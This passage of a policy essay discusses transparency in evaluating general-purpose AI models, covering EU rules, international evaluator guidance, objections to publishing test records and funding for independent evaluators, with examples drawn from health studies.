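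The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more legal weight. As Dhar and colleagues note, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluations and adversarial testing of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the law's term for risks of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Developers can voluntarily sign the Code to show that they comply, but the Act binds them either way. The Code includes expectations about giving outside evaluators appropriate access. Who qualifies as an evaluator was still under discussion in mid-2026, when the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on independence and qualifications.

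None of this appears to give a dermatology clinic a right to learn which version of ChatGPT answered its questions. The EU rules on evaluations focus on systemic risks, which do not include mediocre advice about acne. Rules elsewhere rely even less on outsiders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 136 provisions on evaluation and found that 90 rely on self-assessment and only 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering both.

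Governments are also trying to agree on methods. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, issued guidance for third-party evaluators in July 2026. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) states that the network aims for internationally recognised ways of measuring advanced AI. Such guidance could help evaluators in different countries use the same methods, but it cannot make a company disclose a version number.

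### Objections to open records

One objection is that published questions can leak into training data and inflate later models' scores. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that developers can more easily remove test questions from their training data if a public database lists them. It also suggests delaying publication or giving access only to verified researchers.

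The first reply depends on developers' cooperation, so evaluators need their own check. SecureBio keeps some tasks private and regularly compares models' scores on them with their scores on its other tasks. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, focusing at first on models that handle images as well as text.

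A small set of private questions can detect only serious leaks of the published ones. Suppose a chatbot gets 38 of 40 published questions right (95%) and 16 of 20 private ones (80%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +34 points, so chance could explain the gap. Several teams could get a clearer answer by pooling their private questions, but someone would have to maintain the pool and run the tests. Researchers also have to send private questions to the company that runs the chatbot, so the questions do not stay entirely private. Fresh questions are therefore safest the first time they are used, but published ones are still needed for comparison with earlier studies.

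Companies object that full records could expose trade secrets, and some records could help people build weapons. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) points out that evaluators have secrets to protect too, such as unpublished questions, and argues that current methods protect them poorly.

These are good reasons to withhold particular details, but they don't justify withholding whole records. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends being as open as possible by default, with exceptions for sensitive material such as dangerous datasets. Under STREAM, a company that withholds a detail for security reasons can still meet a criterion if a third party confirms it. Readers have to trust the third party, and other researchers still can't repeat the test, but this is better than an unexplained gap. SecureBio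 tells readers whether removing material affects its conclusions.

For health studies, these concerns are mostly small. A date, a version number and an answer about vitamin D reveal little that a competitor or criminal could use. A company may have stronger reasons to keep its system prompt secret, but it can still say when the prompt changed. Patients' records are the main exception, but researchers can publish invented cases in full and give verified teams controlled access to real ones.

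Standard formats can also favour information that is easy to record. A model's temperature setting is a single number, but a conversation with a patient takes pages and may not fit the available fields. Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that their format works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports human preference judgements. The trial by Bean and colleagues would be particularly hard to record in this format because each result depended on a person as well as a model.

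Reporting formats can change, though researchers' habits may change more slowly. OpenAI notes that evaluators used to treat models like chatbots, asking one question and getting one answer, while current models can use tools and work through many steps. *Every Eval Ever* can already record conversations and tool use, and contributors can propose new fields. Participants in discussions reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) thought that report templates could be useful but questioned how flexible they should be, given the variety of evaluations.

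The objection is strongest when funders or journals turn a record into a score. A team could fill in every field for ten easy questions and look better than one that had carefully observed patients but left some fields blank. Partly for this reason, Reuel and colleagues do not grade or rank completeness. They want to show readers what is missing rather than enforce a standard. A small set of common fields, with room to describe anything unusual in full, carries less risk than a long form in which every field counts equally.

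Finally, the people who have to standardize the data often gain the least from it. A machine-learning team can convert its log files automatically, but a dermatologist who copied 75 answers from a website into a spreadsheet has no such files and may never use the shared database. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* replies that evaluators already have the answers and need only convert, check and upload them. This underestimates the effort for teams without a programmer, although a spreadsheet template with the right column names would remove much of it.

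Reusing existing test results could save a lot of money, but mainly for people other than those who produced them. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the tests in their database would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model, $4,000 with a cheaper one, or $370,000 with a more expensive one. These figures rest on rough assumptions, such as 1,000 short questions per benchmark, and exclude the cost of human graders. In health studies, reusing the graders' marks could save even more per answer.

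The project offers major contributors co-authorship, which may attract academics but doesn't pay for anyone's time. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls charitable funding for independent evaluators unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make an evaluator less dependent on the company it is testing, though still dependent on the industry. The fund could also pay data managers to help small clinical teams prepare their records, which the teams would otherwise have to do in the evenings.
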